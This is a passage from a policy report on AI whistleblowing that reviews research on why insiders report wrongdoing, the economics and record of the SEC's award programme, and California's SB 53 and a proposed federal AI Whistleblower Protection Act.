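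Beri and Baker cite these interviews to support their finding on moral motives. The interviews avoid the bias towards famous people, but they too cover only whistleblowers who succeeded, so they cannot make up for the lack of data on colleagues who stayed silent.

The interviews are stronger evidence of how reporting harmed the whistleblowers. Of the 22 insiders, 18 described pressure from their companies, and at least eight described devastating financial losses. Half of all interviewees had stress-related health problems. The cases took 4.9 years on average. Only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the pharmaceutical industry afterwards. Most interviewees thought the payment was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers.

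An award may therefore matter most as compensation for these losses, even to people who would never report for profit. But an award that arrives after five years can't cover living expenses in the meantime. Kesselheim and colleagues suggest temporary financial or medical support during the case.

### Whistleblowers compared with silent colleagues

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) makes the comparison that Beri and Baker could not. It uses the 2010 survey of US federal employees discussed earlier, in which 3,770 people said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency in the past year. The researchers compared 1,764 who had reported it to someone able to act with 1,312 who had not reported it at all, leaving out people who had told only friends, family or co-workers.

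They then estimated how each of 14 factors related to the odds of reporting (the number of people who reported divided by the number who did not). The table gives the most relevant results. Its last column applies each result to this group's 57% reporting rate to show the size of the difference.

| One point higher on the scale for | Odds of reporting multiply by | 57% would become |
|---|---|---|
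| Concern for others | 1.32 | 64% |
| Understanding which bodies handle reports | 1.16 | 61% |
| Belief that the organisation is fair | 1.13 | 60% |
| Loyalty | 0.88 | 54% |
| Importance of protection and anonymity | 0.85 | 53% |
| Doubts about the evidence or its seriousness | 0.83 | 53% |
| Fear of reprisal | 1.00 | no clear change |
| Importance of bonuses, promotion and other job benefits | 1.05 | no clear change |

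Concern for others had the strongest link with reporting, which supports the view that moral motives distinguish whistleblowers from silent colleagues. But the differences are modest, and part of the link may come from how the survey measured concern. One item was whether people would "go to bat for the rights of others" even at the risk of ridicule, which is close to asking whether they would blow the whistle.

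The loyalty scale also mixes the pull of loyalty (L) with social cost (S), which the inequality in the first section keeps separate. Some of its questions concern harm to the agency's reputation (L), and others concern relationships with co-workers (S). The link between loyalty and silence became marginal once the researchers allowed for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost.

Employees answered the survey after they had decided whether to report, so some may have described their values in a way that justified their choice. The timing could also hide the effect of fear. A whistleblower who suffered reprisals may have become more afraid afterwards, and would then seem at least as afraid as a colleague who stayed silent out of fear. The survey therefore does not rule out that fear of reprisal deters reporting, especially since people who cared more about protection were less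 likely to have reported.

To reduce the influence of hindsight, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 online workers about their values and workplaces before revealing that the study was about whistleblowing. Again, people were more willing to report if they cared more about others and less willing if they valued loyalty more. No other factor had a clear effect. This time, however, the wrongdoing was hypothetical.

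The federal cases were also milder than the ones that worry AI staff. About 60% involved waste, and only 4% involved a danger to public health or safety. About 80% of the whistleblowers reported only within their own agency. Telling a manager about a wasteful contract takes less courage than telling a regulator that an AI company has lied about a safety test.

### Experiments on fairness and loyalty

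In three of their five studies, all with people recruited online, Waytz and colleagues ran experiments to test whether changing someone's values changes what they do. Surveys can show that values and reporting go together, but they don't test this.

In an initial study of 83 people, those who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report offences ranging from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in these values accounted for about 8% of the variation in willingness.

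Next, they asked 142 people to write short essays on why being just is more important than being loyal, or the reverse. On a seven-point scale, willingness to report averaged 4.98 after the essays on justice and 4.47 after those on loyalty, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. When they repeated the experiment with 151 people and presented the essays as a separate study, the difference was 0.36 standard deviations.

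In both experiments, the essays changed how people would treat friends and relatives but made no clear difference for strangers. Closeness mattered more than the essays did. In the first experiment, willingness to report fell from 5.42 for a stranger to 4.31 for a friend, about twice the gap between the two groups of essay writers.

Waytz and colleagues also asked 135 people to recall a real decision about whether to report someone they knew. Those who had reported the person rated fairness 8.0 out of 10 as a reason, and loyalty 4.7. Those who had stayed silent gave almost the opposite ratings. People may have reconstructed their reasons afterwards, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give.

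The last study came closest to real reporting. In it, 157 people wrote an essay on either fairness or loyalty among online workers, then saw careless work that they believed another worker had done. The researchers asked them whether that person had broken any rules and should be blocked from future studies. People who had written about fairness were 0.37 standard deviations more willing to report than those who had written about loyalty. At that difference, a randomly chosen person from the fairness group would be more willing than one from the loyalty group about 60% of the time.

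These effects are large enough to matter if they are real and last. But the participants risked nothing and had never met the careless worker. When several laboratories have repeated experiments with such brief prompts together, they have often failed to reproduce the effects. Dungan and colleagues cite another study in which a reminder of loyalty to the group made people more willing to report unethical behaviour. Loyalty may not always lead to silence, since members of a group may also report misconduct to protect it.

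### Lessons for training, certification and hiring

Most people who report seem to have a moral motive, but many who stay silent probably have one too, so training that only tells AI staff to be ethical would add little. In the federal survey, employees whose agency had taught them how to report and what their rights were did not report more often, but when they did report, they were more likely to use internal channels. Employees who understood which bodies handle reports reported more often, and those who had doubts about the evidence reported less often.

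AI companies' training should therefore cover how much evidence a report needs, as well as the rules and the reporting channels. Beri and Baker propose that an AI whistleblower office also advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. Such advice would help in cases like the misreported cyberattack test described in the first section.

Certification might also create a wider loyalty. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society, and van Houwlingen and colleagues argue that reminding people of the wider groups they belong to may make reporting easier. This fits the mixed evidence on loyalty, but an essay that takes a few minutes is a poor guide to the effect of years in a profession. In HealthDay's *For Drug Company Whistleblowers, Hardship Often Follows*, Kesselheim recommends "nurturing this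 kind of ethical sense in workers" as well as offering enough money, though his interviews did not test how to nurture it.

The survey also gives a rough idea of how much a developer could reduce reporting by choosing loyal staff for secret work. Suppose the developer chose people who scored two points lower than the federal employees on concern for others and two points higher on loyalty. If the survey's correlations are causal and the two effects simply combine, the share who would report would fall from 57% to about 37%. Most of those reports would go to managers, however, and if the managers had ordered the violation, they would only learn who was unhappy.

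Such a developer might gain more by building the secret team from close friends, because people are much less willing to report a friend than a stranger. But careful selection does not silence everyone. Six of Beri and Baker's 30 cases came from intelligence work, including three from the US National Security Agency, which vets its staff and restricts what they know far more strictly than most companies do.

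## The US securities regulator's awards: paying for tips

The SEC promises money in advance, unlike most of the people and organisations that Beri and Baker's whistleblowers turned to. It had no general authority to pay for tips until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 (Givati, *Of Snitches and Riches*, 2017). Since then it has had to reward people whose information leads to large enough sanctions. By the end of September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024).

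### From tip to payment

A whistleblower's claim goes through five steps.

1. The whistleblower sends the SEC a written tip, usually through its website. The tip must be voluntary, so it has to arrive before investigators ask that person about the subject. It must also contain original information, such as facts the person learned at work or an analysis that reveals something not generally known.
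2. An SEC office staffed by lawyers, accountants and market specialists sorts the tips. A good one may lead the enforcement division to open an investigation, or help with one that is already under way.
3. If the resulting case brings sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website. Whistleblowers then have 90 days to apply for an award.
4. SEC lawyers ask the investigators how much the tip helped, and recommend whether to pay and what percentage. Applicants can ask the SEC to reconsider its preliminary decision, and can challenge a final refusal in a federal appeals court.
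5. The SEC pays between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. If several people helped, they share that amount.

The last step, paying the whistleblower, depends on what the violator pays. In September 2025 the SEC approved an award for a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions and identified key witnesses, but it paid nothing because it had collected nothing in the case, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The SEC pays awards from a special fund, which it fills with monetary sanctions from violators.

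The SEC presumes that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if that comes to no more than $5 million and they did nothing to count against them. In larger cases, it considers how significant the information was and how much the person helped. It can pay more to someone who also reported internally and less to someone who waited too long or took part in the violation. In the fiscal year to September 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it. People who share some of the blame can therefore still be paid, which matters because they often know the most.

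The Dodd-Frank Act also lets whistleblowers hide their identity, even from the SEC, if they act through a lawyer, but they must identify themselves before they receive any money. The SEC may not reveal information that could identify them, with some exceptions, and it removes details such as the name of the case from its public award decisions. These rules protect whistleblowers from retaliation and from angry colleagues, but the evidence may still point to its source if few people had access to it.

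The SEC also punishes companies that try to stop people from reporting. It brought 11 such cases in fiscal 2024, including one in which J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million. Seven other companies paid a total of just over $3 million over employment and exit agreements, some of which made staff give up their right to an award. In July 2024, OpenAI's anonymous whistleblowers made the same allegation about their company. Penalties of this size would matter little to a large AI developer, but the cases establish that such terms are illegal.

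### The odds of an award

In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. The year before, it awarded more than $255 million to 47 people, two of whom shared about $98 million.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tips received | about 24,980 | about 27,000 |
| Tips from the same two people | more than 14,000 | about 12,000 |
| People awarded money | 47 | 48 |
| People awarded, compared with all tips | 1 in 530 | 1 in 560 |
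| The same, without those two people's tips | 1 in 230 | 1 in 310 |
| Average award | $5.4 million | $1.3 million |

These ratios are only rough. Most of the people who received awards in 2024 had sent their tips in earlier years, when the SEC received fewer tips. The ratios also compare a number of people with a number of tips, and one person can send many. Most importantly, they group an employee with copies of false accounts together with a stranger with a suspicion about a share price. Anyone can send a tip, and about 38% of those awarded money in fiscal 2024 were outsiders.

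Someone whose information has already contributed to a successful case has much better odds of an award. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, a success rate of about one in seven. This figure probably understates a well-informed insider's chances, since some applicants claim awards for cases unrelated to their tips. The one-in-ten chance of success assumed in earlier sections is far too high for the average tip but not unreasonable for an insider with good documents.

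The amounts also vary a great deal from year to year. The SEC refused all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By 10 August, however, it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people, as Wang (2026) reports in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. The mean award was about $3.5 million, well above the year before, so the "historic low" in the title must refer to some other average. An insider deciding whether to risk a career cannot easily predict how generous the SEC will be when it decides their claim.

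### How large an award should be

Economists have asked what award would deter violations at the lowest cost. The answer starts with the company's decision. Suppose that a violation would earn it a gain G, that the sanction is S, and that p is the chance that somebody's report leads to the sanction. If the company cares only about money, it will obey the law when

p × S > G, or equally p > G/S

A company that stands to gain $5 million from a violation and risks a $50 million sanction will obey the law if the chance of being caught is above 10%. If the sanction is only $10 million, the chance must be above 50%, so the regulator needs many more insiders to be willing to report and has to offer them larger awards. Givati concludes that minor violations may call for larger awards than serious ones, because the law usually punishes them less.

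Leaving moral motives aside, an insider who would lose C by reporting, with a chance q that the report succeeds, needs an award of more than C/q. If reporting would cost an engineer $1 million and the chance of success is one in two, the award must exceed $2 million. If the chance is one in ten, the award must exceed $10 million, and even at the SEC's top rate of 30% the sanction would have to be more than $33 million. Givati suggests that young employees of a start-up may need more than older workers about to retire from a car manufacturer, because they have more future earnings to lose. Most AI researchers are closer to the young start-up employees.

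The SEC departs from this logic by basing awards on how much whistleblowers helped the investigation. Its criteria include neither the whistleblower's losses nor the company's gain. Givati criticized the SEC's 2011 rules for this, and the criteria in the SEC's latest report still omit both factors.

An earlier paper, Givati's *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016), complicates the advice to pay whistleblowers more when they have more to lose by reporting. It found that the best award does not always rise with that potential loss, or with the risk of false reports. A likely reason is that very large awards also tempt people to invent violations, and at some point the harm from extra false reports may outweigh the benefit of extra honest ones. The later article avoids this problem by assuming that the government has already chosen to rely on whistleblowers and wants to deter violations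 as cheaply as it can.

An award must also stay below the sanction. Otherwise a manager and an employee could agree to break the law, have the employee report it, and share the profit. With a 30% award and a $10 million sanction paid by the manager, the two would lose $7 million between them, so they would profit only if the violation earned them more than that. If the company pays the sanction instead, they could profit from the award alone, which is one reason to reduce awards for people who took part in the violation.

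In these models, whistleblowers compare sums of money, but most actual whistleblowers say they don't. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, asked instead how readily a regulator should act on tips and how heavily it should punish the companies exposed. They found that the best policy depends on why people report. For example, someone who wants to see an employer suffer will respond to heavier penalties, while someone who mainly wants a clear conscience may report whatever the penalty is. Since many of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers had mixed motives, a regulator could not safely design its policy around a single motive.

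### Experiments on money and approval

Paying for tips could fail if it weakens the moral motive to report. Butler and colleagues tested this with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some participants formed three-person "firms" of a manager and two employees, and the rest played members of the public. Each firm first did team tasks to build loyalty. The manager could then increase the firm's earnings by solving difficult multiplication problems or by "breaking the law", which cost every member of the public $1.

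Each employee had to say in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. A report cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In half of the conditions, whistleblowers received $5, which left them $2.50 better off. The researchers also varied whether members of the public could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face, and whether the public knew that the violation had cost them money.

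| Share of employees willing to report | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its loss, faces | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its loss, no faces | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its loss, faces | 18% | 57% |

The reward raised willingness to report by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four comparisons. It made no difference in the fourth, where the public knew of its loss but could not respond. Butler and colleagues suggest that employees may have felt a stronger inner duty to report when the victims knew about the harm, and that money displaced it. They had not designed the experiment to test this explanation, and each percentage comes from only 20 to 34 people, so the exception may be due to chance.

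The prospect of public approval was associated with more reporting only when the whistleblower was paid and the public knew of its loss. When the public did not know, the chance of being judged made people less willing to report, probably because they expected disapproval. A skipped safety test at an AI company is closer to the second case, since nobody outside can see the danger. Anonymity may therefore matter more to AI insiders than to people who expose a harm the public easily understands.

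The experiment is weaker evidence of how much money it would take to get an employee to report. Participants risked only $2.50, their reports always led to a penalty, and Butler and colleagues left out any reaction from co-workers.

An experiment with real employees had a different result. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked staff of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on whether their colleagues had come to work. He told some of them about the penalties absent colleagues might face, and promised others that the government would never see the reports. He offered some people in each group money for reporting an absence.

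| Share who reported a colleague as absent | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague might be punished | 15% | 10% |
| Report would not reach the government | 6% | 12% |

Payment doubled reporting when the reports could hurt nobody, but reduced it by a third when colleagues might be punished. Fiorin attributes the drop to people's dislike of being paid to harm others. The participants in Santa Barbara were also paid to harm someone, but that person was a manager they had just met, who had taken money from strangers. The Afghan employees had to report people they worked with for an offence that many may have thought minor.

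Other research also found that awards can backfire. In an experiment in Berger, Perreault and Wainberg's *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, award programmes in certain contexts led to less reporting than offering nothing. Feldman and Lobel concluded from the experimental surveys in *The incentives matrix* that a reward would produce fewer reports in some cases. Butler and colleagues, however, cite two laboratory experiments besides their own that favour rewards. In one, even modest rewards made people more likely to report. In the other, on tax evasion, rewards had a strong effect, with little sign of crowding out.

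The results conflict less if crowding out depends on the situation. Payment seems most likely to backfire when it comes at a colleague's expense, and most useful when the offence is clearly wrong but no identifiable victim is asking for help. SEC awards should be easier to accept because they come from sanctions that usually fall on a company. But a heavy sanction would also hurt colleagues who hold shares, as many AI employees do. A regulator might reduce the problem by presenting the award as compensation for a lost career.

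### Evidence from real fraud cases

The best-known field evidence comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), as summarised by Butler and colleagues. The study covered 216 shareholder lawsuits over alleged fraud at large US companies. Employees brought only about 18% of the cases to light. They exposed 41% of the frauds where they could claim an award under the False Claims Act because the government had lost money, and 14% of the rest.

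The difference is large, but awards may not explain all of it. The act applies mainly to industries that sell to the government, such as health care, and these differ from other industries in many ways. Health care staff, for example, may recognise fraud more easily because a bill for treatment nobody received is plainly false. The study also includes only fraud that somebody discovered, so if awards expose cases that would otherwise have stayed hidden, the comparison could understate their effect.

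Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) came closer to isolating the effect of money by studying False Claims Act lawsuits around the time of court decisions that strengthened the financial incentives to sue. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also joined a larger share of them, and more ended in a settlement, which suggests that the extra money did not mainly attract weak claims. Together with the earlier study, this is good evidence that awards expose more fraud, but it does not show that they would work equally well for violations that have no dollar amount attached.

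Awards might also prevent violations, but this is harder to measure. In the Santa Barbara experiment, managers broke the law less often when employees could earn a reward, but only about 8% of the 103 managers broke it, too few to show a clear effect. Butler and colleagues note that companies that lobbied against the awards in the Dodd-Frank Act tended to have weaker compliance programmes and poorer governance than others. These companies may have opposed the awards because they had more to fear from their own staff.

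### False tips

Money could encourage people to accuse innocent companies. The SEC's main defence is to pay only when a tip contributes to a successful case, so an invented story earns nothing unless it survives an investigation. But SEC staff still have to read the tip. Two people sent more than half of all tips in fiscal 2024 and about 44% in fiscal 2025. The SEC can also ban people who file three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five people in fiscal 2025. But this rule applies only to award claims, so it would not stop somebody from sending thousands of useless tips.

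Deliberate lies seem to be a smaller problem than the many weak tips. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, note that fraudulent reports have not caused major trouble for several US programmes. Their model shows why the programmes might depend on American conditions. Where retaliation is severe, whistleblowers need larger awards, and larger awards require tougher penalties for lying. These awards and penalties work only if courts can reliably tell true accusations from false ones. If courts often make mistakes, honest people risk being punished as liars and the programme becomes unworkable.

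If false reports often succeed, a company may be punished even when it obeys the law, and so has less reason to obey. Givati argues that the regulator should then offer a larger award, because this increases true reports more than false ones. That may hold in his model, but it would be a risky policy for an office that could not yet tell true reports from false ones. Improving its investigations would be a better first step.

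Protection from retaliation can also increase the number of reports without making them more useful. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which protected employees reported more misbehaviour, as expected. But the improvements in detection and deterrence that the theory predicted did not appear, and false claims explained only part of this. *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier, 2023) describes an experiment in which a manager could embezzle money and an employee could trigger an investigation. The results suggested that immunity and anonymity could deter wrongdoing but also damage later cooperation between manager and employee. The experiments suggest that a regulator should not judge a programme by the number of tips it receives, but neither is a reason to withhold protection from people who might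 lose their careers.

### Bypassing the company, and screening out whistleblowers

An employee who could earn millions from the SEC has less reason to tell a manager first, so the company may lose the chance to correct the problem quickly. According to *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, this concern explains much of the resistance to awards in other countries. British regulators have rejected such awards.

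Awards may not always have this effect. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a model in which an employee learns of a crime before the company commits it. If she objects internally and the company stops, she gives up the award but avoids the personal strain of exposing her employer. If the award is modest, objecting internally is still the better choice for staff who can easily speak up inside the company. Above a certain size, the award is too much to give up, and most employees stop reporting internally.

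The SEC tries to encourage internal reporting by paying a higher percentage to whistleblowers who used it. In fiscal 2024 it gave more than $37 million to a whistleblower whose persistent internal complaints had led the employer to investigate itself and report to the SEC. The objection that awards discourage internal reporting is also weaker when senior managers ordered the violation. Butler and colleagues warn that such managers can use an internal report to organise a cover-up. An AI company's staff would need to know who approved a false safety report before they could tell whether it was safe to complain internally.

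Employers may also respond by changing whom they hire. In De Mot and Mungan's model in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (2024), an employer may turn down a productive applicant whom it expects to report violations for an award. An AI developer could instead protect itself by compartmentalising its work.

### Long delays

Whistleblowers can wait years for their money. The SEC has to investigate and win the case before anyone can apply, and each application then goes through several layers of review. The SEC's last two annual reports do not give the average time this takes. The pharmaceutical cases described earlier, brought under a different law, took 4.9 years. Whistleblowers may also have to wait for payment after the SEC grants an award. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid out about $170 million, almost three times what it awarded that year, mostly because it still owed money from earlier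 decisions.

A programme could pay part of the award early, or support whistleblowers while the case continues, as Kesselheim and colleagues suggest. Either way, some of the money would go to people whose reports produced no result.

### What AI lacks

The SEC's awards depend on large sanctions, and AI rules often provide for small ones or none. Under the SEC's threshold, a whistleblower whose report led to a $900,000 fine would receive nothing. Lowering the threshold would not make fines large enough to deter violations. If a company can earn $100 million by releasing a model without the required tests, and the fine is $10 million, it would gain from breaking the rule even if it were certain to be caught. A report might still be valuable if it let a government stop the release, but someone would then have to fund the award from another source.

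Awards also work best where the violation is clear. In fiscal 2025, more than half of the SEC's tips concerned market manipulation or fraudulent investment offers, both long-established offences. Securities law could already cover some misconduct at AI companies. An engineer who could show that her employer had misled investors about a safety test might qualify for an SEC award, and her chances would improve as AI companies go public. But if the company had told investors the truth about a dangerous model, or had said nothing about it when the law didn't require disclosure, she might have no violation to report.

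Finally, AI has no equivalent to the SEC's staff. The SEC's whistleblower office alone employed 18 lawyers in September 2024, and the agency also has specialists who sort tips and investigators who build cases. An AI office would need people who could tell from test results whether a company had weakened a test or an unhappy employee had misunderstood it. Many of the people best qualified to do this now work for the companies the office would investigate. The office would also need the power to demand internal records. Without this expertise and power, more true reports would fail and more false ones would succeed, so insiders would need larger awards to take the same risk.

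## AI whistleblower laws and bills in the United States and Europe

AI whistleblower laws and bills try to stop employers from punishing people who report, but they mostly don't pay for tips as the SEC does. In the inequality from the first section, they raise the value of protection (P) and leave the expected award (A) at zero. An insider's protection depends on where they work, what their job is, and above all whether the conduct they want to report is illegal.

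### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no single law that protects whistleblowers in all private companies. Federal statutes cover particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and the states have their own rules. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, describes section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code as the most important law for AI staff, because most developers of the largest models have their headquarters in California. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report a breach of any federal, state or local law, either to a government agency or inside the company, and forbids employers to adopt policies that would prevent such reports.

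Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports something dangerous but legal. LawAI imagines a company whose tests show that a model, with a little manipulation, gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and one of the testers wants to tell the government. Unless the release broke a law or regulation, section 1102.5 would not stop the company from firing her. She might persuade a court that the firing went against public policy, but even with a lawyer's help she would struggle to predict the outcome.

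Trade secret law has the same gap. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who explained a secret model design to an official because it was dangerous, though legal, could therefore be fired and sued.

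Some states directly protect employees who report danger. Illinois protects any employee who reports an employer's activity that they believe in good faith poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. New York has a similar standard, which Ganz and Koch recommend as a model for AI laws. An AI engineer may therefore have broader protection in Illinois than in California.

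A law could also protect too many disclosures. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. Publicly disclosing a dangerous capability might also help someone copy it. These risks are good reasons to limit protection to reports made inside the company or to officials, but they don't justify protecting only reports of illegal dangers.

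### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some safety commitments into legal duties, so staff can report a company for breaking them. It also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law.

California's SB 53 protects all employees who report a breach of the law, but only "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk that involves no breach, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety testing team clearly qualifies, but a training engineer who happens to see the team's alarming results may not. LawAI calls the boundary ambiguous.

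The danger must also be very large. The definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so in one of a few listed ways: by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Conventional explosives are not on the list, so a tester who found that a model gave terrorists useful advice on bombs would probably have no protection for reporting it.

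The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers* notes. A government can break an international agreement while acting lawfully at home, and SB 53 would then do little to help an insider who wanted to report it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must update the whistleblower every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Employers must also give staff written notice of their rights every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower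 Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). These rules could help employees who do not know their company's policy or who expect the company to ignore their report. But the company still runs the channel, and SB 53 does not require the independence from executives and company lawyers that Ganz and Koch recommend.

Covered employees can also report to the state attorney general or a federal authority. CalMatters says the public cannot obtain these reports through a public-records request. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the attorney general must begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports by January 2027. The summaries should give a first indication of whether employees are using the law.

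An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, legal fees and a court order to stop it. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

### Whether California's protection is an illusion

Critics think SB 53 protects whistleblowers less than it appears to. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, points to late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Among other changes, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

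Narrow definitions have badly weakened a whistleblower law before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud against shareholders. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) recounts that two senators who wrote the provision later complained about how the Department of Labor interpreted it. The department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a listed company's private subsidiary. Congress had to amend the law in 2010. The term "covered employee" could cause similar trouble, since an AI company writes its own job descriptions.

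Even if a safety tester clearly qualifies, her employer may argue that she was only doing her job and not blowing the whistle, because finding and reporting risks is her ordinary work. Ganz and Koch warn that states protect such "duty speech" inconsistently. Section 1102.5 rules out this argument, but only for reports of illegal conduct.

The best argument for SB 53 is that it gives staff more illegal conduct to report. Large developers must publish a safety framework and can be liable for breaking it. The law also bars them from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Any employee in California can report either violation. In 2025 Bullock and Arnold doubted that misreporting the test in their cyberattack example was illegal. In California it now probably would be, if the attacks could cause catastrophic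 harm.

The narrow drafting may also have helped the law pass. LawAI thought an early version was "clearly drafted to minimize controversy". Some prominent opponents of SB 1047, a broader AI bill the governor had vetoed, approved of it.

Calling the protection an "illusion" is therefore too strong for an employee who reports a broken commitment. It is more accurate for a contractor, or for an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that her company never promised to prevent. Each developer also writes its own framework and can make its promises so vague that few acts would break them.

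### The federal bill

The bill before the US Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role. They could report:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

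AI company employees could report violations to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to act. They would need only a reasonable belief that what they reported was true.

The federal bill would not require the danger to be catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues note that the "substantial and specific" standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not made them wait for a catastrophe. They give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face and warned the government. SB 53's protection for catastrophic risks would have covered that employee only if they had the right job and evidence of a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under the federal bill, a specific and serious danger to the public could have been enough.

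A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. She would have to show that her report contributed to the employer's action, and the employer would then have to prove that it would have done the same without the report. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or require her to go through private arbitration first.

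This burden of proof would matter in disputes like those at OpenAI, which gave few details of its reasons for dismissing three safety researchers. If such a dispute involved a protected report, OpenAI would have to prove its reasons. But the bill does not list METR or Redwood as recipients of protected reports, so talking to them would not by itself count as making one.

LawAI thinks the bill meets almost all of its recommendations. Gitau and colleagues also support it, but they identify several gaps:

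- **The employer's response.** The whistleblower might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. An employer could point to a token response as its defence.
- **State law.** The bill covers breaches of federal law only, so a breach of SB 53 would not count unless it also involved one of the other two kinds of report.
- **Outside evaluators.** Staff of an organisation that tests a developer's models may have no contract with the developer and therefore no protection from it.
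- **Visas.** The bill does not mention immigration status, so foreign employees would still risk losing their visas.
- **Penalties.** A company that retaliated would have to compensate the whistleblower but would pay no fine. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, and prison for individuals who retaliate deliberately.

The bill does not mention equity either, and courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares. If a court counted only salary, a year of double back pay would give the median Anthropic engineer about $557,000, based on Ganz and Koch's pay figures. Equity is about half of her pay, so the doubling would only replace the equity she lost.

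Even the bill's supporters disagree about whether the law should protect people who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch, two of Gitau's three co-authors, advised against such protection in their own guide the same month because it would be unprecedented in the United States.

Congress had not passed the bill when Legal 500 reviewed it on 5 November 2026. In June, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the defence bill was still open to additions at the start of December. If neither route succeeds before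 this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the original bill.

The bill has considerable outside support, including a letter from 22 groups described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The next Congress may also be more interested in AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for rules on the most advanced models, but says it is unclear what can become law under a Republican president.

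Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken California's protections. It would replace state safety laws for the most advanced models with federal ones, according to a sponsor's office quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lau and colleagues cite a later report that the sponsor was rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict. If Congress overrode SB 53's safety duties without replacing them with equivalent ones, AI company employees in California would have fewer violations to report.

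### New York's appeal to AI workers

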